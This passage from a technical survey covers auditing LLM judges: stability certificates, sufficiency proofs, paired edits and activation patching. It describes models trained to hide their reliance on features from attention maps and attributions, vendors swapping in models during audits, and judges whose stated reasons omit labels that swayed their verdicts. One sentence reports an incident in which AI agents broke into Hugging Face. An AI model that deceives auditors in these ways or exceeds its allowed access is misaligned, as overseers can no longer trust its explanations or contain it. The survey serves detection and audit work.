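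Bilodeau and colleagues also have a positive result, which is that running the model on enough changed inputs can answer the auditor's question. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, and that some value within a range of length $\delta$ moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$. The output can't jump, so it must differ from its original value over a stretch of about $2\varepsilon/L$ around that point, unless the point is near the edge of the range. A random test value falls in this stretch with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and $n$ tests detect the effect with probability

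$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each test has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so five tests detect it about 92% of the time. There are no false alarms, because a model that ignores the feature never shows a change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

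Nobody has a useful value of $L$ for a large LLM judge, but an auditor doesn't need one if they can list and test every possible change. There are 99 figures from 0.1 million to 9.9 million in steps of 0.1 million. If the judge always returns the same score for the same input, 99 runs show how it responds to each figure in this document. Testing every change in style is impractical, because ten sentences with six possible wordings each already give more than 60 million versions.

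### Stability certificates

Certificates for explanations are much less developed than those for predictions. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) even says that they barely exist. One of the more practical examples is the stability certification algorithm in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It works with any attribution method and needs only the model's outputs.

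The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring tokens, such as the top quarter, masks the rest and records the model's prediction. It then restores up to $r$ of the masked tokens at random and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The *stability rate* $\tau_r$ is the share of all possible restorations that leave the prediction unchanged. The algorithm estimates it from $N$ random restorations, and the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

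$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the chosen error and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, the formula gives $\ln(20)/0.02 \approx 149.8$, or 150 samples. If the prediction stays the same in 141 of them, the estimate is 0.94 and the auditor can be 90% confident that the true rate is at least 0.84. Halving the error to 0.05 requires 600 samples, and neither sample count depends on the length of the document.

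Jin and colleagues also use the samples to test *hard stability*, which requires that no restoration of up to $r$ tokens changes the prediction. If none of 22 sampled restorations changes the prediction, the auditor can be 90% confident that at most 10% of all such restorations would. This does not guarantee hard stability, since some restorations could still change the prediction. An earlier method gave strict guarantees, but for a modified classifier that averages its predictions over many randomly masked copies of the input. When each copy kept a quarter of the features, the guarantee covered at most two restored features.

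A high stability rate is weak evidence that the selected tokens mattered. A judge that gives every summary a 2 has a stability rate of 1 for any selection, including a random one. The rate also compares predictions on two partly masked texts, so the stable prediction may differ from the judge's score for the full document.

The certificate can fail to reveal that an explanation omits the decisive token. Suppose an explanation leaves out 300 tokens, including "4.2", and restoring "4.2" always reverses the verdict. With $r = 3$, only about 1% of the possible restorations include "4.2", so the stability rate is still about 99%.

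Jin and colleagues tested the algorithm on image classifiers and on a RoBERTa model that classified tweets. For images, all four attribution methods had higher stability rates than a random selection. For RoBERTa, the differences between methods were less clear, so stability is a doubtful way to choose an attribution method for a text evaluator.

Other certificates cover the model's internals. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how to prove that the same $k$ tokens get the largest attention weights under every sufficiently small change to the input. The demonstration used a very small model with 16-entry vectors. Such a proof would rule out an attention map that changes with slight disturbances, but Clef-flash's decision head could have perfectly stable attention to the image and still decide without using the image. *Certified Circuits* (2026) gives stability guarantees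 for circuits, the sets of internal components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. It warns that people may mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

### Proving that part of the input is enough

A stronger kind of certificate proves that some of the input fixes the verdict. A set of features $S$ is *sufficient* if the verdict $\hat a$ stays the same for every allowed value $z$ of the other features:

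$$\hat a(x_S, z_{\bar S}) = \hat a(x) \quad \text{for all allowed } z.$$

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that has three inputs and two classes. The second and third inputs are fixed, and the first can take any value from 0 to 1. Calculating bounds layer by layer shows that the score for class 1 must stay between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 always scores higher, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient to determine the prediction.

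To find a small sufficient set, a program starts with the whole input and removes one feature at a time, letting that feature's value vary. After each removal, a verifier (software that proves statements about a network or finds a counterexample) checks whether the verdict could change. If it could, the program puts the feature back. The resulting set is *minimal*, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee, but a different sufficient set may be smaller.

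Each check is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Bassan and colleagues speed up the search by merging neurons that behave alike and tracking the error this introduces. A set that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original. If a check on the reduced network is inconclusive, the program splits some of the merged neurons and retries. The search still averaged about two minutes for a handwritten digit and nearly three hours for a small photograph of a traffic sign.

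The sets also depend on how much the other features may vary. For images of digits, the average set had 59 of the 784 pixels when the others could change by up to 0.007, and 219 pixels when they could change by up to 0.012. An auditor who reads that a set of pixels "suffices" needs to know how much the other pixels were allowed to change.

Sampling is much faster but can be misleading. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, searched film reviews and tweets for the smallest sufficient sets of words, meaning sets that preserve the prediction however every other word's embedding varies within a box around its nearest neighbours. They also examined sets from Anchors, a popular method that tests candidate sets on random variations of the text. For one type of network, the Anchors sets for film reviews preserved the prediction in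 99.6% of random variations on average, but only 12.5% of the sets were provably sufficient. Anchors is designed only to achieve a high success rate under sampling, but the exceptions matter if someone may search for them.

La Malfa and colleagues used small networks and texts of up to 100 words. When they let embeddings vary more freely, the sufficient set for one ten-word review was the entire review. Such a result is correct, but an auditor can't learn from it which words mattered.

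### Turning a sufficiency proof into a dependence test

If the two revenue figures are sufficient for the judge's score of 2, no allowed change to the style can alter the score. This would help an auditor who has to rule out style. But it doesn't prove that the score depends on the figures, because for a judge that always gives a 2, every set of input features is sufficient.

Even a minimal sufficient set can be misleading, because it may not be necessary for the score. Suppose a table repeats the revenue figure from the sentence, and either copy is enough for a score of 2. The sentence alone is then a minimal sufficient set, but changing only the sentence leaves the score at 2.

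La Malfa and colleagues describe a more useful check, which they use to detect bias. It fixes every word except the ones in question and tests whether the fixed words are sufficient to guarantee the prediction. In some film reviews, the words other than proper names were not sufficient, so some allowed change to the names alone would reverse the prediction. An auditor could apply the same check to the revenue figures. If the rest of the document is sufficient, the check proves that no allowed change to the figures would alter the verdict. If it isn't, the verifier returns a change to the figures that does.

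However, a counterexample in embedding space may not correspond to any real word, and the allowed region around "4.2" may not include "2.4". Running the judge once with "2.4" in the source is an easier and more relevant test of whether the score depends on that figure. Verification is more useful for negative claims, such as that no rewording within stated limits would change the score, because no number of sample runs can prove them.

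### How far the proofs scale

Proofs about language models remain limited to small models or narrow tasks. The annual competition for neural network verifiers has only one language benchmark, a medical safety task. Bassan and colleagues' method solved the benchmark's examples in under a second each on average, but the network was simple and the changes applied to an embedding of the input.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, trained a larger model, BERT, to output a set of words meant to be sufficient for each prediction, but did not prove that each set was sufficient. On a task that compares two sentences, replacing the other words at random left about 95% of predictions unchanged, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The sets contained more than half the words on average, and the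 95% is a measured rate that does not guarantee any one prediction would stay unchanged. They also proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even if a fixed baseline replaces all the other features, and harder still if those features can take any value within a region.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) isolated a circuit with three connections in a model the size of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads. The circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani proved that it chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that each connection was necessary for some of those prompts. To make the proofs possible, Somani changed the model's architecture and replaced learned attention with short programs, so the proofs don't apply to the original model. For a similar task with brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 heads.

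In one of Somani's smaller experiments, a program replaced an attention head. Retraining restored the model's behaviour, but the model had learned to bypass the program. An auditor who examined the program's attention could have found a sensible pattern that the output no longer depended on.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends provable guarantees for circuits to continuous ranges of inputs, but its experiments use vision models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives guarantees for a restricted kind of transformer. Neither comes close to proving anything about an ordinary LLM judge reading a document of several thousand tokens.

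### Which claims the guarantees support

The guarantees support different claims about a verdict:

| Guarantee | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A change to the marked content alters the verdict | Dependence under that change, and therefore presence and transmission |
| The rest of the input is provably sufficient | No dependence on the marked content within the allowed changes |
| The marked content is provably sufficient | No dependence on the rest within the allowed changes |
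| The marked content has a high stability rate | None of the four |
| The most attended tokens stay the same under small changes | None by itself, though it makes an attention record used to argue for transmission less fragile |
| A circuit provably needs each of its connections | Dependence on those components, for the circuit and inputs in the proof |

Statistical bounds on how often a judge's verdicts are wrong, such as those in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), do not support any of the four claims about a particular verdict.

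The guarantees in the table can establish correct weighing only if the auditor specifies how much the score should change. For example, the auditor could claim that the judge's expected score rises by at least two points when "4.2" in the source becomes "2.4". One pair of runs can confirm this for one document, but the two-point threshold has to come from the task's scoring rules.

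## Explanations altered to mislead an auditor

A dry run or a proof describes the model that the auditor tested. A vendor that controls the judge and wants it to pass can influence how its attention map or attribution looks. Since 2019, researchers have built models that keep their accuracy and still rely on a feature while the displayed scores highlight other features.

### What researchers have managed to hide

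Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to put little attention on words they needed. In one task, a biography's label depended only on whether its pronouns were male or female. An ordinary BERT model labeled every biography correctly and, at the position where it made its prediction, gave the pronouns 80.8% of its attention, averaged over heads. A manipulated version was 99.9% accurate but gave them less than 0.001%. Without the pronouns, BERT was only 72.8% accurate, so the manipulated version must still have relied on them. Checking each head separately wouldn't have helped, because in another version even the head that put the most attention on the pronouns gave them less than 0.001% on average.

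Hiding the attention sometimes reduced accuracy. On film reviews with an irrelevant sentence added, an LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61% when its attention to the review was hidden, while BERT's stayed above 90%.

Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students predictions about whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. Gender improved the models' accuracy by about three percentage points. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention highlighted, but none when they saw manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter's alternative attention also hid gender but scored 1.00, because it usually highlighted a single uninformative word.

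Methods that rerun the model are vulnerable too. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that predicted reoffending, violent crime or credit risk purely from race or gender. LIME and SHAP made these classifiers look harmless by attributing their decisions to features that had played no part in them. This is possible because both methods query a model on altered cases that look unlike real ones, so the model can treat those cases differently. Similarly, an attribution for the summary judge could highlight the revenue figures when the score depends on style.

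*Fairwashing* (2019) gave its name to the practice of using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. *How do I fool you?* (2019) tested the effect of misleading explanations on 41 law students. Each saw either the actual rules of a bail model, which used race and gender, or one of three simplified explanations of it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the rules would have trusted the model enough to deploy it, compared with 70% and 88% of those who saw the two explanations that left out race and gender. Those explanations matched the model's predictions about 97–98% of the time, so checking them against its predictions would not have exposed them. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference is large.

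### Do these results apply to ordinary models?

These models were built to mislead, so they don't show how often an ordinary model's attention maps are misleading. This objection holds when developers are debugging their own judge, because nobody is working against them and ordinary training doesn't particularly reward a model for hiding its attention. In that case, the error rates from a dry run are a better guide.

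The reply is much weaker if a vendor offers an attention map to someone else as proof, because a certificate has to withstand deliberate manipulation. None of these experiments used a modern LLM judge, so it is unclear how hard one would be to manipulate. But BERT lost less accuracy than the simpler models when its attention was manipulated, which is a reason to doubt that more capable models are harder to manipulate.

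### Where misleading maps come from

An honest developer can mislead an auditor by accident. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues proved this in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022) for surrogates that imitate a complex model across a whole dataset. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the shares of two groups that the complex model approves. Suppose the surrogate approves a fraction $T$ of the cases that the model approves and a fraction $F$ of those it rejects, with the same fractions in both groups. The surrogate then understates the gap by

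$$\Delta\,(1 + F - T).$$

For example, a judge might pass 60% of summaries from its vendor's model and 40% of equally good summaries from competitors. With $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$, an honest surrogate would pass 58% and 42%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 because the surrogate imitates the judge imperfectly.

A vendor that wants to pass the audit could train a judge to produce misleading attention maps, or submit whichever of several judges has the best maps. It could also alter the maps or run a different model during the audit.

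The person who writes the content under evaluation may also have a stake in what the map shows. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which a tiny change to an input greatly altered gradient-based attributions but barely affected the prediction. Those results rely on inputs that can vary continuously, as pixels can, so they apply less directly to text. But a company whose summaries are under evaluation can try many wordings, even if the judge's weights are secure. An auditor can reword the summary in several harmless ways and recompute the map each time. If the map changes a lot while the score stays the same, the auditor shouldn't rely on the map.

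Training can also make attention maps less reliable as evidence, even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose an attention check passes 85% of verdicts that depended on the revenue figures and 20% of those that did not. A pass then multiplies the odds that a verdict depended on the figures by 4.25. The developer notices that good judges tend to pass and starts rewarding attention to the figures during training. The judge can get this reward by relying on the figures more, or by attending to them without using them. If the check now passes 98% of dependent verdicts and 90% of the others, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.09, so it is almost worthless as evidence even though the maps look better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim for it.

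The evidence on such training is mixed. Lee's retrained decision head attended to defects much better but did not become detectably more faithful, while the vision-language model in *Attend to Evidence* came to rely more on the marked evidence. Developers may also train on other attribution scores. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys methods that penalise a model during training if its attributions differ between groups. This may make the model fairer, but it also makes equal attributions weaker evidence of fairness. Pruthi and colleagues point out that any insight from attention depends on knowing what the model was trained to do. An auditor should therefore ask which scores the developer used to train or select the judge, and test the judge with a measure the developer did not use for either purpose.

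### Fixing the judge before choosing the method

The simplest defence against altered maps is for the auditor to get the weights from the vendor and compute the maps independently. Before the audit, the vendor should publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter does. The auditor can then confirm that every test used the same weights. The audit record should also identify the prompt and the code.

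This doesn't prove that customers receive verdicts from the same model. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues consider a company that gives auditors a special interface and may run a different model behind it (*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, 2023). They prove that an auditor who sees only that interface can't detect the switch if the substitute meets the standard. More queries don't help, because they only provide more information about the substitute.

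Their remedy is to compare the interface with a source that the company doesn't control. For a judge, this could be customers' own records of documents and verdicts. If the records are complete and the judge always gives the same output for the same input, one mismatch is enough to reveal a switch. If the records are imperfect, let $p$ be the share that would match for an honest vendor and $\gamma$ the share of verdicts that a dishonest vendor has changed. For verdicts with two possible values, the expected share of mismatches is

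$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.95$, an honest vendor would have about 5 mismatches in 100 comparisons, and a vendor that changed 20% of verdicts would have about 23. In an experiment with census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 comparisons. They also prove that the company must not supply the estimate of $p$. Otherwise, a dishonest vendor could claim that only 77% of records normally match, which would make 23 mismatches seem normal.

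Even a map computed from the right weights can mislead if the vendor trained the judge to produce it. The auditor should therefore keep the choice of attribution method secret until the weights are fixed. Slack and colleagues had to build separate classifiers to fool LIME and SHAP, which suggests that a model built to fool one method doesn't automatically fool another. If a vendor has prepared for two of six suitable methods and the auditor picks two of the six at random, the chance that the vendor has prepared for both is 1 in 15.

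The methods should measure different things, because manipulated models can hide the same information in different ways. Some of Pruthi and colleagues' models compensated for low attention to certain words with larger vectors at those words, which value-weighted attention might reveal. Their LSTM instead moved the information into neighbouring words. When they set its attention to the pronouns to zero, it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time, so value-weighted attention on the pronouns would have missed this.

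### Exposing a false explanation

Testing an explanation on new cases may not reveal that it is misleading. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that misleading surrogates continued to imitate a model well on groups of people they were not built for, and even imitated other models. But it suggested that they might fit particular subgroups badly. Shamsabadi and colleagues later based a detector on this idea. In the example of the biased judge, a faithful surrogate makes similar errors on both kinds of summary. A surrogate that hides the bias must wrongly reject more of the vendor's summaries or wrongly pass more of its competitors'. The detector checks for this difference. When a simulated company knew about the detector and tried to evade it, the difference was still more than 10 percentage points.

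That detector needs an explanation that makes predictions, which an attention map doesn't. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, test attribution scores with a method called AXE. For each case, AXE takes the features the explanation ranks highest and finds other real cases with similar values for those features. It then predicts the model's output on the original case from the model's outputs on the similar ones. If the explanation is right, the predictions should be accurate.

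Rawal and colleagues recreated the deception of LIME and SHAP in ten models. AXE scored the true explanation higher than the false ones in all ten. Its predictions were 96–100% accurate for the true explanation and 68–77% accurate for the false ones. Of two measures that alter features and record the change in output, one was wrong in three tests and the other in seven. Like LIME and SHAP, these measures rely on altered cases, which the model may treat differently from unaltered ones. Removal tests could fail for the same reason.

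Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, look for the hidden feature directly, using only records of a model's inputs and outputs. They fit one formula to all the records:

$$C(x) \approx F\Big(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Big).$$

Here $C(x)$ is the model's output and $J$ is the set of features available to the formula. $G$ is a starting estimate, $f_j$ is how much feature $j$ changes that estimate, and $F$ turns the sum into a probability if the output is a category. Fitting the formula with random sets of features hidden makes each $f_j$ informative by itself. In ten experiments with deceptive models, this method ranked the feature the model actually used first in at least 89% of cases. LIME and SHAP did so in no more than 5%, with one exception. Because the method never queries the model, the model can't behave differently on test cases.

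An auditor could apply either method to thousands of past verdicts, using features such as whether the revenue figures match, how long the summary is and who produced it. But both methods find features that predict a verdict, which may not be the ones that cause it. If short summaries usually contain wrong figures, length will predict the scores of a judge that checks only the figures. The deceptive models also relied on a single feature in a table of data, and separating several related features of a text would be harder.

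The auditor should also compare the maps with direct tests that change the content and measure the effect on the verdict. If the map highlights the figures but the score stays the same when they are changed in a relevant way, the auditor should trust the test over the map. The changed document must look ordinary so that the judge can't treat it as a special case. One disagreement between map and test doesn't prove deception, since Lee found a misleading map in a model that nobody had trained to deceive. If the vendor's judge produces more disagreements than the auditor's own dry-run copies, the auditor has reason to examine how the vendor trained it.

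### The access that detection requires

Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation method that sees only inputs and outputs can certify fair reasoning. In their proof sketch, an unfair model behaves like a fair one on every case the auditor tries, so both models get the same explanations. Their argument doesn't cover methods with access to the weights. They also assume that the model can distinguish the auditor's queries from ordinary use, so an auditor without the weights should at least send unannounced queries that resemble real traffic.

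Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model's internals helps auditors detect manipulated responses. They simulated developers who answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Detectors that saw only the predicted label did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05. Using more queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but using larger detectors rarely did. The study tested small classifiers with swapped responses rather than AI judges with falsified attention maps, so its results are evidence only that internal access can help.

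Detectors may also fail on kinds of deception they weren't trained on. In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, detectors with full access to four large language models averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training, but 0.67 on other kinds.

Auditors without access to a model sometimes train an imitation of it and explain the imitation instead. *Rule of Thumb* repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings this way. Several imitations were about equally accurate, at 69–72%, but their SHAP and LIME explanations differed from one imitation to another. A company could therefore dismiss an unwelcome finding by attributing it to the auditor's choice of imitation.

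Regulators and outside investigators often lack the access they need. Rawal and colleagues note that the EU AI Act doesn't always give regulators full access to a model or let them run it on new inputs. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Under similar terms, an auditor of the summary judge could not recompute its maps or alter the revenue figure to see whether the score changed.

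## Changing the content and measuring the verdict

An auditor who can run the judge on new documents can test directly whether the score depends on the revenue figure, by changing the figure and seeing whether the score changes. The test works on every kind of evaluator, needs only inputs and outputs, and doesn't rely on any explanation of the score. The hard parts are choosing the edits and interpreting the results.

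### Paired edits and controls

In a paired edit, the auditor runs the judge on two versions of an input that differ in one specified way. Suppose the summary judge's expected score rises from 2.1 to 4.4 when the auditor changes the source's revenue figure to match the summary. The summary is identical in both runs, so its length and clumsy style can't explain the rise.

The auditor also needs a control edit, which is a similar change to content that should not matter. The source might list the company's 310 employees, a detail the summary leaves out. Changing 310 to 130 should leave the score near 2.1. If the score rises after this edit too, the judge may be reacting to something other than the match between the revenue figures.

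A more thorough design tests every combination of figures in the source and the summary. The table gives invented scores for two judges. One compares the summary with the source. The other checks the summary against what it learned in training, that this company's revenue was 4.2 million.

| Source | Summary | Judge that compares | Judge that remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million | 4.2 million | 4.5 | 4.5 |
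| 4.2 million | 2.4 million | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 2.4 million | 4.2 million | 2.3 | 4.4 |

The judges give the same scores whenever the source says 4.2 million. An auditor can tell them apart by changing that figure in the source, but not by planting errors only in the summaries.

Such tests are hard to interpret when the evaluator may remember the right answer. In simulated court cases, *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) planted an error in counsel's material while the correct record was available to the AI judge. The error reached only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), but the paper acknowledges that the judges may have recalled the cases instead of checking the record. Under the basic prompt, only 9% of rulings explicitly corrected the error, so the rulings seldom help to settle which happened. Using invented companies and figures would avoid the problem.

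A medical study shows why the auditor should compare pairs instead of just counting the errors a judge flags. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct records of AI agents working with patient data and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight judges then assessed the correct and faulty versions separately. The main measure was

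$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty}) - \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{correct}).$$

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and about the same share of the faulty ones. An auditor who looked only at the faulty records would have concluded that the judges caught more than half of the errors. But for errors that left the final answer unchanged, $\Delta$ was −0.01, because the judges saw the same text for the correct and faulty records. Showing the judges the agent's actions raised $\Delta$ to between 0.46 and 0.49, and adding the database's responses raised it to 0.81 and cut false alarms to 7%.

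*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about accuracy. One set of machine-written checks for security reports caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. If 90% of the test reports are flawed, as can easily happen when testers plant errors, these checks are 89% accurate. On a balanced set they are 52% accurate, barely better than guessing. An auditor should therefore report results on correct summaries alongside those on faulty ones.

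### Labels and scales that should not matter

A score can depend on the revenue figures and also on something that should not affect it. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested for this by attaching false labels to pairs of answers. They told the judge that one answer dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels and asked again. On 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. Source labels also had an effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% when the labels were swapped.

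In their written reasons, the judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label. The 30-point difference for GPT-4o means that its verdict changed on at least 30 of the 100 pairs, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Trusting a recent explanation more than one from 1950 may be reasonable, at least on a scientific question. That defence is weaker for short stories, where GPT-4o still favoured the newer label by 16 points. Even when using the date is reasonable, the judge should mention it in its reasons.

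A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most judges again did not mention the dates in their reasons. The exceptions were Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, which mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons for choosing between explanations, though their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On stories, the same two judges mentioned it in 0% and 5% of cases, and Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned it, though its verdicts shifted by 71 points. These are all old models, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current judges. But a judge's failure to mention a label is not good evidence that the label had no effect. For the summary judge, an obvious test is to swap labels that identify which company's model wrote the summary.

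The numbering of the rating scale should not matter either. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed it, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. A judge that follows the descriptions should then give a 4 where it previously gave a 2. In November 2026 they reported results for seven judges on five benchmarks. They converted each reversed score $s$ back with $6 - s$ (or the equivalent for a ten-point scale) and measured how often it agreed with the original. Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original prompt a second time and calculated

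$$\text{deficit} = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}},$$

where each $A$ is a rate of agreement with the first run.

On news summaries, reversing the scale added about 17 points of disagreement for Gemma-4-31B and about 4 for GPT-5.4, compared with a repeat run. Gemma repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time, but its reversed scores agreed with the original ones only 80.8% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Without the repeat run, the two judges would have looked equally robust. Reversing the scale lowered agreement below the repeat-run level in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them.

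For six of the seven judges, the effect on summaries was smallest when they rated consistency with the source, the criterion closest to checking a revenue figure. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they can check against an outside text, but GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern.

An auditor can combine scale reversal with paired edits. Some judges might respond to an error by writing a lower number, whichever way the scale runs. Such a judge would appear to penalise the wrong revenue figure under the normal scale but would reward it under the reversed scale.

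### Following an error through the model

Paired edits show that a change in the figure altered the score, but not how. An auditor with the model's weights can follow the effect through the layers by activation patching from the accurate version's run into the other one. If $X$ is the expected score, the effect of a patch is

$$\frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{error}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{error}}}.$$

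Suppose an accurate summary scores 4.4 and the version with the error scores 2.1. If copying one layer's attention output from the accurate run raises the lower score to 3.25, the patch has an effect of 1.15/2.3, or half of the difference.

In *Beyond Scores* (September 2026), Vasava and Jiang applied this method to Themis and Prometheus, two open-weight judges with 32 layers each. They planted single errors in news summaries, including wrong names, wrong numbers, spelling mistakes and wrong tenses. The early feed-forward layers registered the changed word at its own position. In Themis, information about the error then reached the last position through attention in layers 13 to 15. Later feed-forward layers built up the rating, which became readable at about layer 26. Prometheus followed a similar pattern, but its attention band was more spread out and its rating became readable at layer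 25.

Themis tended to give a 2 to summaries with a wrong name or a reversed meaning, a 3 to those with a wrong number, and a 4 to those with a wrong tense. These ratings were broadly sensible, which is some evidence that Themis weighed the errors correctly, although nobody had independently rated how serious the errors were.

These results can help an auditor decide which layers to examine. If attention at the last position falls on the revenue figures only in layer 28, Themis has probably almost settled its rating by then. But Vasava and Jiang patched attention outputs, not attention weights, so their results don't show that a large weight in layers 13 to 15 affects the rating.

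They conclude that these judges follow a coherent evaluation procedure rather than an improvised shortcut. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because they kept only the pairs in which the error changed the rating. The traces therefore show what happens when a judge responds to an error, but not how often it fails to respond. An appendix gives a rough idea of what they left out. In one analysis, only 50–70% of factual errors and 25–40% of readability errors changed the expected rating by at least 0.05, which is a very low threshold. Changes in either direction counted, so some of these errors may have raised the rating.

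A judge's internal assessment may also differ from the verdict it gives. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) report that Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching sentences at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. To find the source of such inconsistencies, they traced which internal connections affected the verdict in five general-purpose models. They found components used for both ratings and yes-or-no answers. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the original judgment, while restoring random connections recovered almost none. Switching off the shared components destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, it generally harmed factual knowledge less than switching off an equal number of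 random components did.

Feldhus and colleagues then copied the activity of these components from a run that led to five stars into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally produce a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became positive in at least 99% of pairs on four of five tasks, which is strong evidence that the model forms a common internal judgment in both formats. The other models were much less consistent. Gemma-3-27B's answer flipped in 97% of pairs on one task but in about 5% or fewer on the rest, and Llama-3.1-8B's flipped in at most 25% of pairs on any task. Feldhus and colleagues argue that these models also form the same judgment in both formats, but that the last stage, which turns the judgment into an answer, often blocks the transferred signal. They acknowledge that the signal itself might instead differ between formats, so the question remains unsettled for these models.

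An auditor should therefore run paired edits in the exact output format customers use. The shared components are another reason not to rely on attention maps. Across the three structured language tasks, they consisted of two to nine feed-forward layers and at most three attention heads in each model, so an attention map would leave out most of them.

Patching is slow, and an auditor might want to replace it with a simple calculation. A reward model's score $r$ is a weighted sum of the entries in its final vector, and each layer adds something to that vector. The score therefore splits into one contribution per component:

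$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \left( w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell \right) + b.$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, $h_0$ is the initial vector, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of layer $\ell$'s attention and feed-forward parts. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) calculated these contributions for the 64 components of each of two reward models and compared them with the effects of patching. The calculation took about 10 seconds per pair of responses and patching took about 30 minutes, but the results didn't match. The mean rank correlations were −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. In one example, the last feed-forward layer made the largest contribution (5.6), while patching the first feed-forward layer had the largest effect (30.3).

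Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, since other components can compensate when a late layer changes. Another likely reason is that an early layer affects everything computed after it, while the formula counts only what that layer adds directly to the final vector. The comparison used only one preference pair for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety), so the correlations could be quite different on other examples. Even so, an auditor who wants to claim that a component influenced the score should patch that component.

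### How often the judge misses an error

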